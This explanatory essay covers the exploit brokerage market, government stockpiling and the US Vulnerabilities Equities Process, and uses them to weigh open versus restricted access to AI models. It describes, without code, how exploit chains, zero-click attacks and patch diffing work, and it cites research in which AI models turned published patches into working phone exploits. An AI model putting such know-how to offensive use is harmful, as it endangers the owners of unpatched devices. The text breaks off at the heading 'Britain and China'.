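# Exploit brokers, government stockpiles and commercial spyware: did keeping hacking tools secret prove safer than publishing them?

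## Exploits, patches and who is allowed to have them

All large software contains mistakes, some of them dangerous. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow, such as reveal private messages to a stranger. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Researchers, companies, criminals and governments all write exploits, and some publish them for anyone to download. Many of the most powerful exploits go into a closed trade instead: exploit brokers buy them from the people who find them and resell them, governments hold them for espionage and police work, and commercial spyware vendors sell governments a complete service for breaking into phones and watching their users. According to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of how the United States and China buy such tools, this work has grown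 into a billion-dollar international industry over about twenty years.

The trade has therefore left a record that bears on whether keeping hacking tools secret proved safer than publishing them. AI developers face the same question now that their models can find vulnerabilities and write exploits. They have to choose between letting anyone download a model, selling access to any customer, and admitting only users they have approved. Developers who restrict access expect, as exploit brokers and governments long have, that a dangerous tool does less harm when few people have it.

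### One flaw, from discovery to the last phone

Suppose a phone turns incoming voice messages into text. It must decode each audio file as it arrives, and it uses a decoder that an outside company supplies to many phone makers. A malformed file can make the decoder overwrite memory it should not touch, but nobody notices this flaw for years. In *Encouraging Vulnerability Treatment*, an OECD overview for policy makers, Bernat (2021) calls such undiscovered flaws latent and adds that every piece of software has an unknown number of them.

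A researcher then finds the flaw, which is now a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability for which no patch exists yet. The word is also used for an exploit for such a flaw. Published counts of zero-days are narrower. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 for 2025, all of which attackers are known to have used before a patch was out. Such lists omit flaws that someone holds quietly or uses without getting caught.

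The researcher writes an exploit that runs her own code inside the decoder. The phone's operating system isolates the decoder from the owner's data, so she needs another vulnerability to get out, perhaps in a driver, the software that operates a piece of hardware. Several exploits used in sequence to take over a well-protected device are called an exploit chain. The phone decodes audio when it arrives, so the owner doesn't have to open or tap anything, which makes the attack zero-click. A government customer might use the chain to install spyware, a program that stays on the phone and reports on its user. Predator, a commercial spyware product, can extract messages, browsing history, contacts and location, according to *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024).

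The invented case resembles a real one. Google Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, built a zero-click exploit chain against Google's Pixel 9 phone from only two flaws, one in a Dolby audio decoder and one in a driver. The team found the Dolby flaw in under two days and the driver flaw in under one, though each search followed several weeks of preparation. It estimated that exploiting the decoder flaw took eight person-weeks and that a basic version of the driver exploit took three weeks. The team was surprised by how little effort the chain required.

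Fixing the flaw takes longer. The researcher in the example tells the decoder company, which writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Phone owners must then wait for the phone maker to build the patch into an update and deliver it. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls the wait between the supplier's fix and the phone maker's adoption of it the "upstream patch gap". In the Dolby case, Project Zero reported the flaw on June 26, 2025. A fix reached ChromeOS, Google's laptop system, on September 18. Samsung patched its phones on November 12, 139 days after the report, and Google patched the Pixel on January 5, 2026. Project Zero had published the details on October 15, so Pixel owners spent 82 days with a flaw that anyone could read about and that they could not fix. One reason for the delay was that Android's staff rated the flaw Moderate, while Samsung rated it Critical.

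A flaw that has been patched or publicly described is called an n-day, and it can still be used against devices that lack the update. The patch itself helps attackers, because comparing the code before and after shows where the mistake was. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured how much patches help when an AI model writes the exploit. They gave publicly available models published fixes to Linux, on whose core Android is built, and had them try to write exploits that would let an ordinary app take full control of a phone. Of 152 candidate vulnerabilities, the models triggered 38 and produced working exploits for 17, at a median of 14.3 hours and $321 each. Adapted to real Pixel phones, the exploits worked in 12 of 14 trials. The models failed on most candidates, but an attacker needs only one that works and has time to look for it. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach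 Pixel phones, although that figure is based on only eight pairings of a flaw with a device.

*Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* (Jungco, 2026) reports, from Google's figures, that more than 40% of Android devices, over a billion phones, no longer receive critical security updates. Bernat uses the term "forever-day" for a flaw whose maker never fixes it. For the owner of an unsupported phone, a patched flaw is effectively the same, because the patch never reaches the phone. Old exploits therefore keep their value. Bernat notes that most attackers try known flaws until they find a system whose owner has not installed the patch, rather than hunting for new ones.

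### What the finder can do with it

On the day a researcher discovers a flaw, they can still publish it, report it to the product's maker, sell it or keep it.

If she publishes everything at once, which is called full disclosure, the maker, the phones' owners and every attacker find out on the same day. All the owners are exposed until a patch arrives, but they know it and can switch off voice transcription. Finders historically did this out of frustration, after companies had ignored their private reports or tried to hide the flaws, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). How much it helps attackers is disputed. Google Project Zero (2019) argues in its disclosure policy that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws barely changes what attackers can do, because a single flaw is normally one link of a chain, and anyone able to build the other links could have found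 a different flaw to start from. That argument was reasonable when turning a bug report into a working exploit took a specialist weeks, but the $321 exploits of Shehada and Qian weaken it, at least for flaws where the models have a published fix to work from.

Reporting usually means coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a patch or a deadline. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from an American centre that handles such reports, avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure" because makers call it irresponsible to publish without a patch and finders call it irresponsible to patch slowly. CERT/CC allows 45 days by default. Project Zero allows 90 days, plus 30 for users to install the fix if it comes in time, but only 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. Until the patch, only the finder, the maker and perhaps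 a coordinator know about the flaw, unless someone else has found it independently, which is called rediscovery. Owners remain exposed to anyone who has, but for a limited time.

The deadline matters a good deal. For over a decade Google's researchers let makers set the disclosure date, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. (Project Zero reserves the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for that arrangement; CERT/CC and most others use it with or without a deadline.) With deadlines, Project Zero had to publish only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch by July 2025. That figure somewhat overstates how well the process works, because a flaw can count as patched before users receive the fix. The Dolby flaw was first fixed on day 84, inside the deadline, but Pixel owners had to wait until January.

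AI has also strained coordinated disclosure. Waiting quietly for a patch makes most sense if the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, and the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that finders can no longer assume this. Greg KH's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) quotes a message in which Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, predicts the "death of embargoes", the agreed periods of silence before a fix. The trend they worry about began earlier. Attackers first used a flaw 63 days after its patch on average in 2018 and an estimated 7 days before it in 2025, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Still, coordinated disclosure has survived so far. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a running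 list of its reports, showed 90-day deadlines on flaws it had sent to Apple at the end of October 2026.

The researcher can also sell the flaw. Some makers pay for reports through bug bounty programmes, so they still learn of the flaw. If the researcher sells to an exploit broker instead, the broker and its customers learn of it, but the maker does not and so cannot patch it. Everyone who owns the phone, including the customers' own citizens and officials, stays exposed to every customer. The researcher also loses track of who has the flaw. DeSombre Bernsen, who consulted about thirty people from the trade and from government, describes exploits passing through several layers of middlemen, and sellers who do not know whether their work went to more than one government.

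Someone who finds a flaw can also keep it secret. Owners of the product are then exposed only to her, until someone steals the exploit or rediscovers the vulnerability. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees think rediscovery is becoming more common, because a small number of technology firms make most of the products that researchers everywhere study. A stockpile is a collection of vulnerabilities and exploits that a government keeps secret for its own use.

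When someone reports or sells a flaw, a few people know about it and the public does not. The difference is that reporting tells the company that can write the patch. An argument about "open" versus "closed" tools therefore leaves out the most common practice among defenders, which is to keep a flaw private for weeks or months so that the maker can repair it, and then publish it.

### What makes a capability closed

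A closed capability is an exploit, tool or AI model whose holder does not publish it and limits who may use it. In the clearest cases it has three properties: few people have it, the maker of the targeted software does not know about the flaw it relies on, and the holder can withdraw access. Exploits that a government agency writes itself and lets only its own staff run, on its own machines, have all three. A flaw under coordinated disclosure does not qualify, however few people know about it, because the software's maker is one of them.

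Having few holders limits the number of possible attackers. Secrecy from the maker keeps the exploit working, which helps the holder but leaves everyone who owns the phone vulnerable. The power to withdraw access matters when the holder has trusted the wrong person. A capability often has only some of these properties, and three cases are hard to fit into the definition.

A licensed attack tool that criminals widely pirate is still a public attack tool, meaning hacking software that anyone can download or readily obtain. The best-known example is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that companies use to test their own defences by simulating an attack. Its seller chooses its customers and can refuse to renew a licence, but this does not stop criminals from using pirated copies. The makers of the software it attacks can also get a copy and study it, so the tool is not secret from them.

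An exploit sold to five governments is harder to classify as open or closed. It is closed in the ordinary sense, because it has few customers and the phone maker doesn't know about it. But the seller cannot take back working code once it has been delivered. If one of the five governments uses it on journalists, the seller can refuse further business and withhold a replacement when the phone maker changes something, but the delivered copy will keep working until a patch stops it. Others may also have the exploit. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that, given the middlemen and the rate of rediscovery, governments can almost never be sure that a capability they have bought is theirs alone. A spyware vendor that runs the exploit from its own servers and sells only the result keeps much more control.

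Some developers keep the sole copy of an AI model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, and let customers use the model only through the developer's servers. Whether such a model counts as closed depends on who the customers are. Shehada and Qian built their exploits with models that anyone could pay to use, and those models are not closed in any sense that matters for security, even though nobody outside the company can copy them. A restricted-access model, which the developer offers only to approved users, does have few holders. But it does not depend on any particular flaw, so restricting access to it does not require keeping flaws secret from software makers. An approved user may report the flaws it finds to the makers or keep them for an attack. The developer can close a user's account within minutes, whereas someone who has sold an exploit outright cannot take it back.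 However, the developer cannot recall exploits that the model has already written for that user. If someone stole the parameters, the developer would lose control of the model as completely as if it had released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

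## How exploits are bought and sold

Much of what outsiders know about exploit contracts comes from the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. Someone broke into the company in 2015 and posted them online. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used them to work out what the company paid for exploits and on what terms. The emails show the cheaper end of the trade, because many sellers dealt only with governments and would not work with Hacking Team. Brokers' own descriptions of their business provide some of the missing information.

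### From first contact to testing

A researcher selling an exploit first has to find a buyer. DeSombre Bernsen found that sellers need to either already have a government contract to sell through or know the name of the right official, so hackers without government connections normally turn to middlemen. In the 2019 talk *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*, Shwartz, a former broker, estimated that a researcher selling directly can reach about five potential clients, who usually learn the researcher's identity. A broker knows more buyers, handles the negotiation and can keep the researcher anonymous. Shwartz's firm charged the buyer a fee on top of the price, 17% for companies and 15% for governments. Other brokers buy an exploit outright and resell it to several clients, or charge clients a subscription.

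Some buyers recruit researchers directly. Hacking Team believed that brokers were simply passing on higher costs, so in 2014 it went to a security conference in Singapore to look for researchers. It signed up one for about $60,000 a year and later paid him a bonus of about $20,000 for a finished Windows exploit.

Buyers cannot judge an exploit without seeing how it works, but once they have seen it, they may no longer need to pay. The seller therefore has to convince them without giving the exploit away. Miller (2007) warned in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* that peculiarities of this market made it hard for researchers to sell their work fairly.

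Sellers usually start by describing what the exploit does without revealing how it works. The description covers the software versions it works on, how often it succeeds, how long it takes and which protections it gets past. Zapparoli Manzoni's *Shaping the future 0-day market*, a presentation by the United Arab Emirates broker Crowdfense, also lists videos and meetings among the kinds of proof a seller may offer. Eventually, though, the seller has to hand over the code. In *Exploit Acquisition Program* (2010), the American broker Netragard describes its own procedure. The two sides sign a nondisclosure agreement and settle a price from the written description. The researcher then hands over the code, which the broker tests before sending a purchase agreement. If the researcher withdraws before signing, the broker promises to destroy what it has received, but the researcher has no way of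 checking that it did.

Testing usually takes 14 days, or 21 if the buyer has questions, according to Shwartz, and the buyer can refuse an exploit that does not match its description. Disputes tend to be about details. Hacking Team found that an Adobe Reader exploit it was buying through Netragard failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1. The description had not listed that version, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000. Crowdfense approves about 15 of every 100 submissions, and no more than five are used in the field, according to Zapparoli Manzoni. Longer testing makes an exploit more dependable, but it also gives the software's maker more time to find and patch the flaw.

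### Instalments and upkeep

After accepting an exploit, the buyer usually pays in instalments and stops paying if the product's maker patches the flaw. Netragard's contract with Hacking Team's American representative required a single payment after a month for exploits costing up to $40,000. For more expensive exploits, the buyer paid half at the start and the rest in two later payments of a quarter each. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, proposed half up front and four monthly payments of 12.5%.

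Both sides lose something from an early patch when the buyer pays for an exploit in instalments that stop once the flaw is fixed. In a hypothetical deal, a buyer agrees to pay $2 million for an exploit chain, with 40% ($800,000) due on acceptance and the rest in twelve monthly payments of $100,000. If the phone maker patches the flaw just after the fourth monthly payment, the other eight lapse and the seller ends up with $1.2 million. The buyer has then paid $300,000 for each month of use, compared with about $167,000 if the chain had lasted the full year.

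The seller therefore has a reason not to pass the exploit to a careless second customer, whose attacks might lead to its discovery. But the same terms mean that the seller loses money if the maker learns of the flaw. A seller who reported it in the fourth month would give up $800,000. The terms also weaken the buyer's incentive to be careful, since a buyer whose reckless use exposes the exploit can stop paying for it unless the contract says otherwise.

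Some sellers offer a warranty, under which they replace an exploit if the flaw it uses is patched. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold Hacking Team an exploit for Adobe Flash Player for $39,000 in April 2015. Adobe patched the flaw within a month, and Toropov supplied another Flash exploit for free.

Exploits also need maintenance, because an ordinary software update can break one even when nobody has noticed the underlying flaw. Buyers therefore pay sellers to adapt the code to new versions. Some governments buy a yearly subscription to everything a firm finds, DeSombre Bernsen reports, while less skilled ones buy a complete spyware service that the vendor maintains for a fixed period. If AI shortens the useful life of exploits, buyers will probably rely more on such arrangements and less on single purchases.

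### Why a buyer cannot check exclusivity

A contract also settles whether the seller may sell the same exploit to anyone else. An exclusive sale gives the buyer all rights to the exploit, while a non-exclusive sale gives the buyer a licence that the seller can also grant to others. Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive sales, and Tsyrklevich infers from this that Toropov often resold the exploits he sold non-exclusively. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked $105,000 for exclusive rights to a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive rights.

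The buyer of an exploit has to take the seller's word that the sale is exclusive. Copying code leaves no trace, and a researcher who signs away the rights still remembers the flaw. The buyer can't ask other governments whether they have the exploit without revealing its own purchase. If the exploit turns up elsewhere, the seller can say that someone else found the flaw independently, and DeSombre Bernsen reports that the buyer has no way to distinguish this from a secret resale.

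Exploit chains make the problem worse, because a chain can be new as a whole and still contain parts that other people own. In March 2014 Netragard's catalogue offered exclusive rights to a Flash exploit for $215,000. It used a modified version of a separate exploit to break out of the sandbox, which isolates such code from the rest of the computer. According to the same catalogue entry, the sandbox exploit had sold on its own, non-exclusively, for $120,000. An exclusive buyer would have shared part of the product with an earlier customer, and a patch for that part might have disabled the whole chain.

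The risk grows with each exploit in the chain. Suppose, again for illustration, that a chain has four exploits and that each has an independent 10% chance of being known to someone else. The chance that no one else knows any of them is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the buyer has about a one in three chance of depending on an exploit that another party could expose.

Reputation is the main restraint on sellers. Shwartz warned researchers who sell an exploit exclusively not to sell it to anyone else later, because most buyers and brokers move in the same circles and would find out. Concern for reputation does not always prevent repeat sales. *Mythical Beasts*, a March 2026 Atlantic Council brief on intermediaries that draws on interviews and two expert roundtables, describes how demand concentrates on a few kinds of iPhone and Android exploit. Participants said this tempts brokers and resellers to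 sell the same exploit to different spyware vendors.

### Advertised prices and confirmed sums

Brokers publish price lists to attract researchers. The listed prices are maximums for the best work, and outsiders usually don't know how much a seller received. The table gives prices from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, compiled in early 2026. TrendAI is a security company that also runs a programme that buys vulnerabilities to report them to product makers.

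| What the exploit attacks | Zerodium, last known list | Crowdfense, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, zero-click chain | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Windows, zero-click | $1 million | $1 million |
| Apache or Microsoft web server | $200,000–500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | not given | $100,000 |

Zerodium was the first company to publish a full chart of zero-day prices. TrendAI now lists it only as a historical reference, so it may have closed or just stopped advertising. Crowdfense has raised its offers considerably since 2023, when SecurityWeek reported a top price of $3 million.

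The highest offer came from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. In September 2023 it announced that it would pay up to $20 million for iPhone and Android exploits and that the end user was a country outside NATO (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). Its chief executive said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public price lists showed. The US Treasury has since sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*.

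Confirmed sums are rare, and the clearest involve a single broker. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker, which Zetter Zero Day identifies as Operation Zero. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, a federal judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency and property. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in its own release of the same title, said he had sold the material for "up to $4 million". The figures may differ because the broker promised $4 million in stages and paid only part of it, or because the two offices were counting different things.

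The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* reports at least eight components, which works out to at most about $160,000 each on the lower sum and $500,000 on the higher. Both figures are far below the advertised $20 million, but the comparison is loose because that price was for a complete chain against a phone, while Williams was selling stolen parts. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) put the value of the stolen secrets at $35 million.

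The Hacking Team emails show buyers bargaining over prices. The company paid $80,500 for the Adobe Reader exploit that Netragard had priced at $100,000. It also talked another seller down from $150,000 to $95,000 for a Windows exploit, although that sale probably fell through. Advertised prices are therefore more useful for judging what buyers want than for estimating researchers' earnings.

Price is also a poor guide to how much damage an exploit can do. Crowdfense offers at least fifty times as much for an iPhone chain as for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet device, yet attackers have used a single exploit for network equipment against hundreds of victims. TrendAI concludes that such exploits are underpriced for the access they give and therefore attractive to states with small budgets. A simpler explanation for the lower prices is that these exploits are easier to produce. Either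 way, price keeps the best phone exploits from poorer buyers but does much less to limit who can buy tools for breaking into company networks.

### Middlemen, and how the United States and China buy

For her comparison of the two countries, DeSombre Bernsen reviewed the literature and analysed data on hacking competitions, but relied most on about thirty interviews she held between December 2024 and March 2025. She interviewed leaders of exploit companies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, American and allied officials, and researchers who follow China. Most spoke anonymously. She acknowledges that many were colleagues and that one was her husband, who ran a government research programme that the study discusses. Her account of American purchasing therefore comes largely from people who take part in it, some of whom would benefit from easier sales, while her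 account of China relies on outside observers and leaked documents.

Interviewees on the American side complained most about middlemen. A former White House cyber official said that a researcher who doesn't know the going rate might sell a good exploit for $100,000, and the government could end up paying $750,000 to $1 million for it. The Atlantic Council brief gives a much smaller mark-up of 10–15% per resale. At 15%, three resales add about half to the price, and raising it from $100,000 to $750,000 would take about fifteen, so ordinary commissions cannot explain the gap. More of it probably comes from brokers who buy cheaply from badly informed sellers, and from the work of turning a rough exploit into a dependable product.

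American contracting rules help create middlemen. Large defence contractors such as L3Harris and RTX can afford the audits and security clearances that classified contracts require, and they pass much of the work to small firms and individual researchers. A new exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months to build, so a small firm may depend on one or two sales a year. The rules are meant to keep out unknown suppliers, and foreigners generally cannot hold American clearances. But interviewees confirmed that some foreigners' work still reaches the government through added layers of contractors, which can hide who supplied it.

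Secrecy adds to the cost. Some agencies refuse to tell vendors what they want, so a firm can spend months on an exploit its customer never intended to buy. Others have bought a company's entire catalogue to conceal which item they wanted. Agencies can also object when a vendor sells to another part of the same government.

China buys exploits differently. Provincial and city police contract directly with local firms, which often carry out the hacking as well as supply the tools. One such firm, iSoon, listed more than fifty clients on its website. DeSombre Bernsen found that Chinese agencies worry less about getting caught, because exposure has had few consequences for them, and that they keep using exploits after a patch is available. The government also holds down the prices it pays. Large Chinese technology companies support the effort, whereas American ones patch flaws that their government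 would like to use. A Chinese law requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the state.

Analysts she interviewed also believe that China shares exploits among its hacking groups, starting with the most skilled. Their best-known example is a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server. One Chinese group was using it two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft on January 5, 2021. Several others had it before the patch came out on March 2, and mass exploitation began the next day. Deliberate sharing would explain that sequence, but so would a leak or independent discovery. If the analysts are right, China gets more use out of each exploit but loses it sooner, while American agencies pay heavily for stealth and for exclusivity they cannot confirm.

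The United States and China also draw on overlapping suppliers. The United States relies on researchers from Europe, South America and allied countries. China relies mainly on its own researchers but increasingly recruits in East Asia and the Middle East. The founder of COSEINC, a Singaporean exploit company, said publicly in 2014 that he would have no problem selling to the Chinese government, and Tsyrklevich records that the firm also offered exploits to Hacking Team. The United States put COSEINC on a trade blacklist in 2021.

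### The case for a regulated market

People who want this trade to be legal but regulated assume that governments will keep buying exploits. Police and intelligence agencies want to read the messages of suspects and foreign officials, and many cannot build the tools themselves. If careful governments stopped buying, researchers could sell to less careful ones. A legal market would at least leave contracts and licences that officials could inspect, and sellers would risk losing legal business if they broke the rules.

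DeSombre Bernsen proposes a broker sponsored by the US government that would buy directly from small firms rather than through a large contractor. It might notice if two middlemen offered it the same exploit, though it could not see sales abroad. Zapparoli Manzoni of Crowdfense argues that a commercial market with fewer middlemen, fairer contracts and proper testing would protect researchers and buyers. He also wants a common method of assessing risk, because people now trade "highly dangerous goods" without considering the effects on society. Crowdfense would profit from the market he describes. The Atlantic Council wants governments to make brokers disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies. It also suggests a voluntary certificate that would speed up licensing for brokers with good records on disclosure and human rights. It hopes this would improve the trade without driving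 legitimate research underground.

Existing limits on trade in these tools have often failed when sales went through intermediaries. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it obtained Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. Netragard stated in 2010 that it sold only to clients based in the United States and never exported exploits. Hacking Team, an Italian company, bought from it anyway through an American intermediary, and the emails show that Netragard knew and agreed. In March 2015 Netragard's founder, Adriel Desautels, wrote to Hacking Team: "We do understand who your customers are both afar and in the US".

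Desautels later gave a different impression. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*, he learned from the leak that his client supplied oppressive governments, and he left the business because he could not tell who he was really selling to. Tsyrklevich says that Desautels closed the programme and later restarted it. Desautels may have known which governments were on the list without knowing what they did with the spyware, but in that case knowing the customer's name was a weak safeguard.

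Supporters of regulation can fairly reply that Netragard's rule was a private promise and that the disclosure they propose is aimed at this kind of resale. Better records would help investigators trace an abused exploit to its seller, and the threat of losing a licence might deter some brokers. People whose phones are targeted would gain less, because even perfectly enforced licensing would only limit which governments may attack them.

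## How governments decide to keep or report a flaw

Governments want to break into the same phones and servers that their own citizens, hospitals and ministries depend on. A government that buys an exploit must decide whether to report the flaw to the product's maker or keep it secret. Its procedure for deciding is called an equities process. ("Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests each department has at stake.) The American version, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, is the best documented.

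### From a secret policy to a public charter

American agencies have used vulnerabilities for hacking since at least the 1990s but had no common procedure for reporting them until 2010, according to OODAloop's *Vulnerabilities the Search for Buried Treasure and the US Government*. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) traces the need for one to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also protects government systems. The agency's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the makers to fix them.

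The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later obtained a redacted copy of the original policy, the U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015). The policy covered flaws that agencies or their contractors discovered and flaws that companies or foreign allies passed on. Agencies mostly ignored it for the first three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, says that only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and that it did so internally, without involving the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. His account appears in the journalist Kim Zetter's 2025 article for Zero Day, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

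The public learned of the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. It let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords. The flaw had been in the code since 2012, and researchers found it in 2014. Bloomberg News then reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it for spying. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies, denied this. To support its denial, it revealed that the government had a formal review process, which it said was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and no public document has settled the matter.

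Daniel followed with a blog post listing questions for any agency that wanted to keep a flaw, such as whether the government would notice if someone else began using it, but he did not explain how officials weighed the answers. Two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, argued in 2016 that the government's refusal to explain was reducing public trust in it, according to The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016). Demands for openness grew that summer, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking NSA attack tools. The White House published a charter in November 2017 in response to those demands, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

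The charter gives the decision to an Equities Review Board with members from ten departments and offices: Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA and Cyber Command take part through Defense. A National Security Council official directs the process, and the NSA handles the paperwork as its secretariat. Companies and independent researchers have no seat on the board.

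A flaw goes to review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter lists what members should consider, beginning with defence: how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether a patch would reach users. They weigh this against the flaw's value for espionage, military operations and police work, including whether the agency has another way to get the same information. They also consider possible damage to relations with companies and other countries.

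The default is to report a flaw. Agencies may keep one only if they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it, and the charter describes disclosure as the right choice in the vast majority of cases. But the charter doesn't weight the criteria, so the strength of the default depends on the people applying it. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for this kind of risk. Even Microsoft, which knows its products better than the board does, struggles to estimate how many medical devices or banking machines contain a particular piece of its code.

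### One flaw before the board

Suppose an NSA analyst, rather than an outside researcher, had found the flaw in the phone's voice-message decoder. The NSA sends the secretariat a description and recommends keeping the flaw secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how reporting the flaw or keeping it secret would affect their work.

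Commerce and Homeland Security want to report the flaw because millions of Americans carry the phone and can't protect themselves against a zero-click attack. Treasury agrees, because bank employees use the phone too. Defense and the CIA want to keep the flaw secret, because several foreign officials carry the same model and the agencies have no other way to read their messages. The NSA adds that the flaw is harmless without a second exploit. Homeland Security replies that the NSA already has one and that other attackers may too.

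The members cannot agree, so they vote six to four to keep the flaw. Commerce uses its right to contest the result, which sends the dispute up through the National Security Council, but loses there too. The board can also compromise by restricting how agencies use the flaw, warning only selected organisations, or telling the maker by unspecified "indirect means". In this case, it limits use to a few named targets and schedules another review in a year.

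Eight months later the NSA sees a foreign intelligence service using the same flaw. It must notify the secretariat, and the members have one business day to decide whether to report the flaw. This time they vote to report it, and the NSA has seven business days to tell the decoder company. The phones remain vulnerable until they are patched. In the real Dolby case, Pixel owners waited 193 days between Google's report and their patch. At that pace, owners in the example would have been exposed for more than fourteen months after the NSA found the flaw. The board's first decision would account for over half of that time, and slow patching for the rest.

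If the NSA had bought the same flaw under a nondisclosure agreement, the board might never have discussed it. Zero Day explains that such purchases are exempt from review, as are flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. The agency must tell the board's chair about each exempt flaw, but the other members learn only the number. Sellers typically insist on nondisclosure so they can sell the same exploit to other customers. The exemption therefore covers many of the flaws that other governments are most likely to have. Under the charter's own criteria, those flaws are among the most dangerous to leave unpatched.

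An agency can also pay for a result without learning how the seller got it. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. Schwartz and Knake proposed banning nondisclosure agreements with sellers. A response in Lawfare, a national security publication, welcomed some of their proposals and called others counterproductive. A ban would probably push some sellers towards other governments, but the present rule lets a seller's contract override a policy meant to protect the public.

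### What the published count can show

For years the government gave only a percentage, saying it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through review. The first count covers 2023. According to a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Senator Ron Wyden published, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities that year, including ten that the board had previously reviewed and decided to keep.

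The document gives neither the number of flaws reviewed in 2023 nor the number kept. If the 39 disclosed were 90% of those reviewed, the board reviewed about 43 and kept about four, but it is unclear how the government calculated its percentage. A flaw that the NSA reports after using it for six years might count the same as one it reports at once. This matters because the ten flaws from earlier decisions make up about a quarter of the year's disclosures. The document does not say how long agencies had held those ten, or whether they gave them up because a rival had found them or because they had lost their value.

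The count also does not show how many of the 39 flaws the makers fixed. American law requires the published report to include that number, but the intelligence office says agencies do not collect it. The law also called for public reports from 2018 on, but only the one for 2023 was available when Zero Day wrote about it. Exempt flaws appear only in a classified version for congressional committees. Wyden's office says even with that version the public cannot tell how often agencies with an interest in hacking outvote those responsible for defence.

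Outsiders have had to estimate the size of the stockpile. At the Defcon hacker conference in 2016, Healey, a Columbia University researcher, asked an audience how many vulnerabilities the NSA held. Most people guessed hundreds, some thousands and nobody dozens, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). Healey's own estimate, based on official statements and interviews, was dozens, with perhaps fewer than ten added each year. Giving up ten in one year is consistent with a stockpile of that size, but also with a much larger one.

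The process can lead to important disclosures. In January 2020, for example, the NSA announced that it had found a critical flaw in Windows 10 and reported it to Microsoft. *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021) explains that an attacker could have used the flaw to read encrypted web traffic and to pass off malicious software as Microsoft's own. It would have been a valuable spying tool. But the NSA chose to publicise this case, and it had previously kept secret another serious Windows flaw, the one behind its EternalBlue exploit, until it lost control of the exploit.

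*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) finds too little accountability and transparency in the process. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, lists critics' demands for private-sector seats, agreed standards of assessment and shorter periods of secrecy. Only the reporting requirement is law. A president can change the rest of the process without Congress's approval, although the administration must notify the congressional intelligence committees of any change. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default.

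### Britain and China

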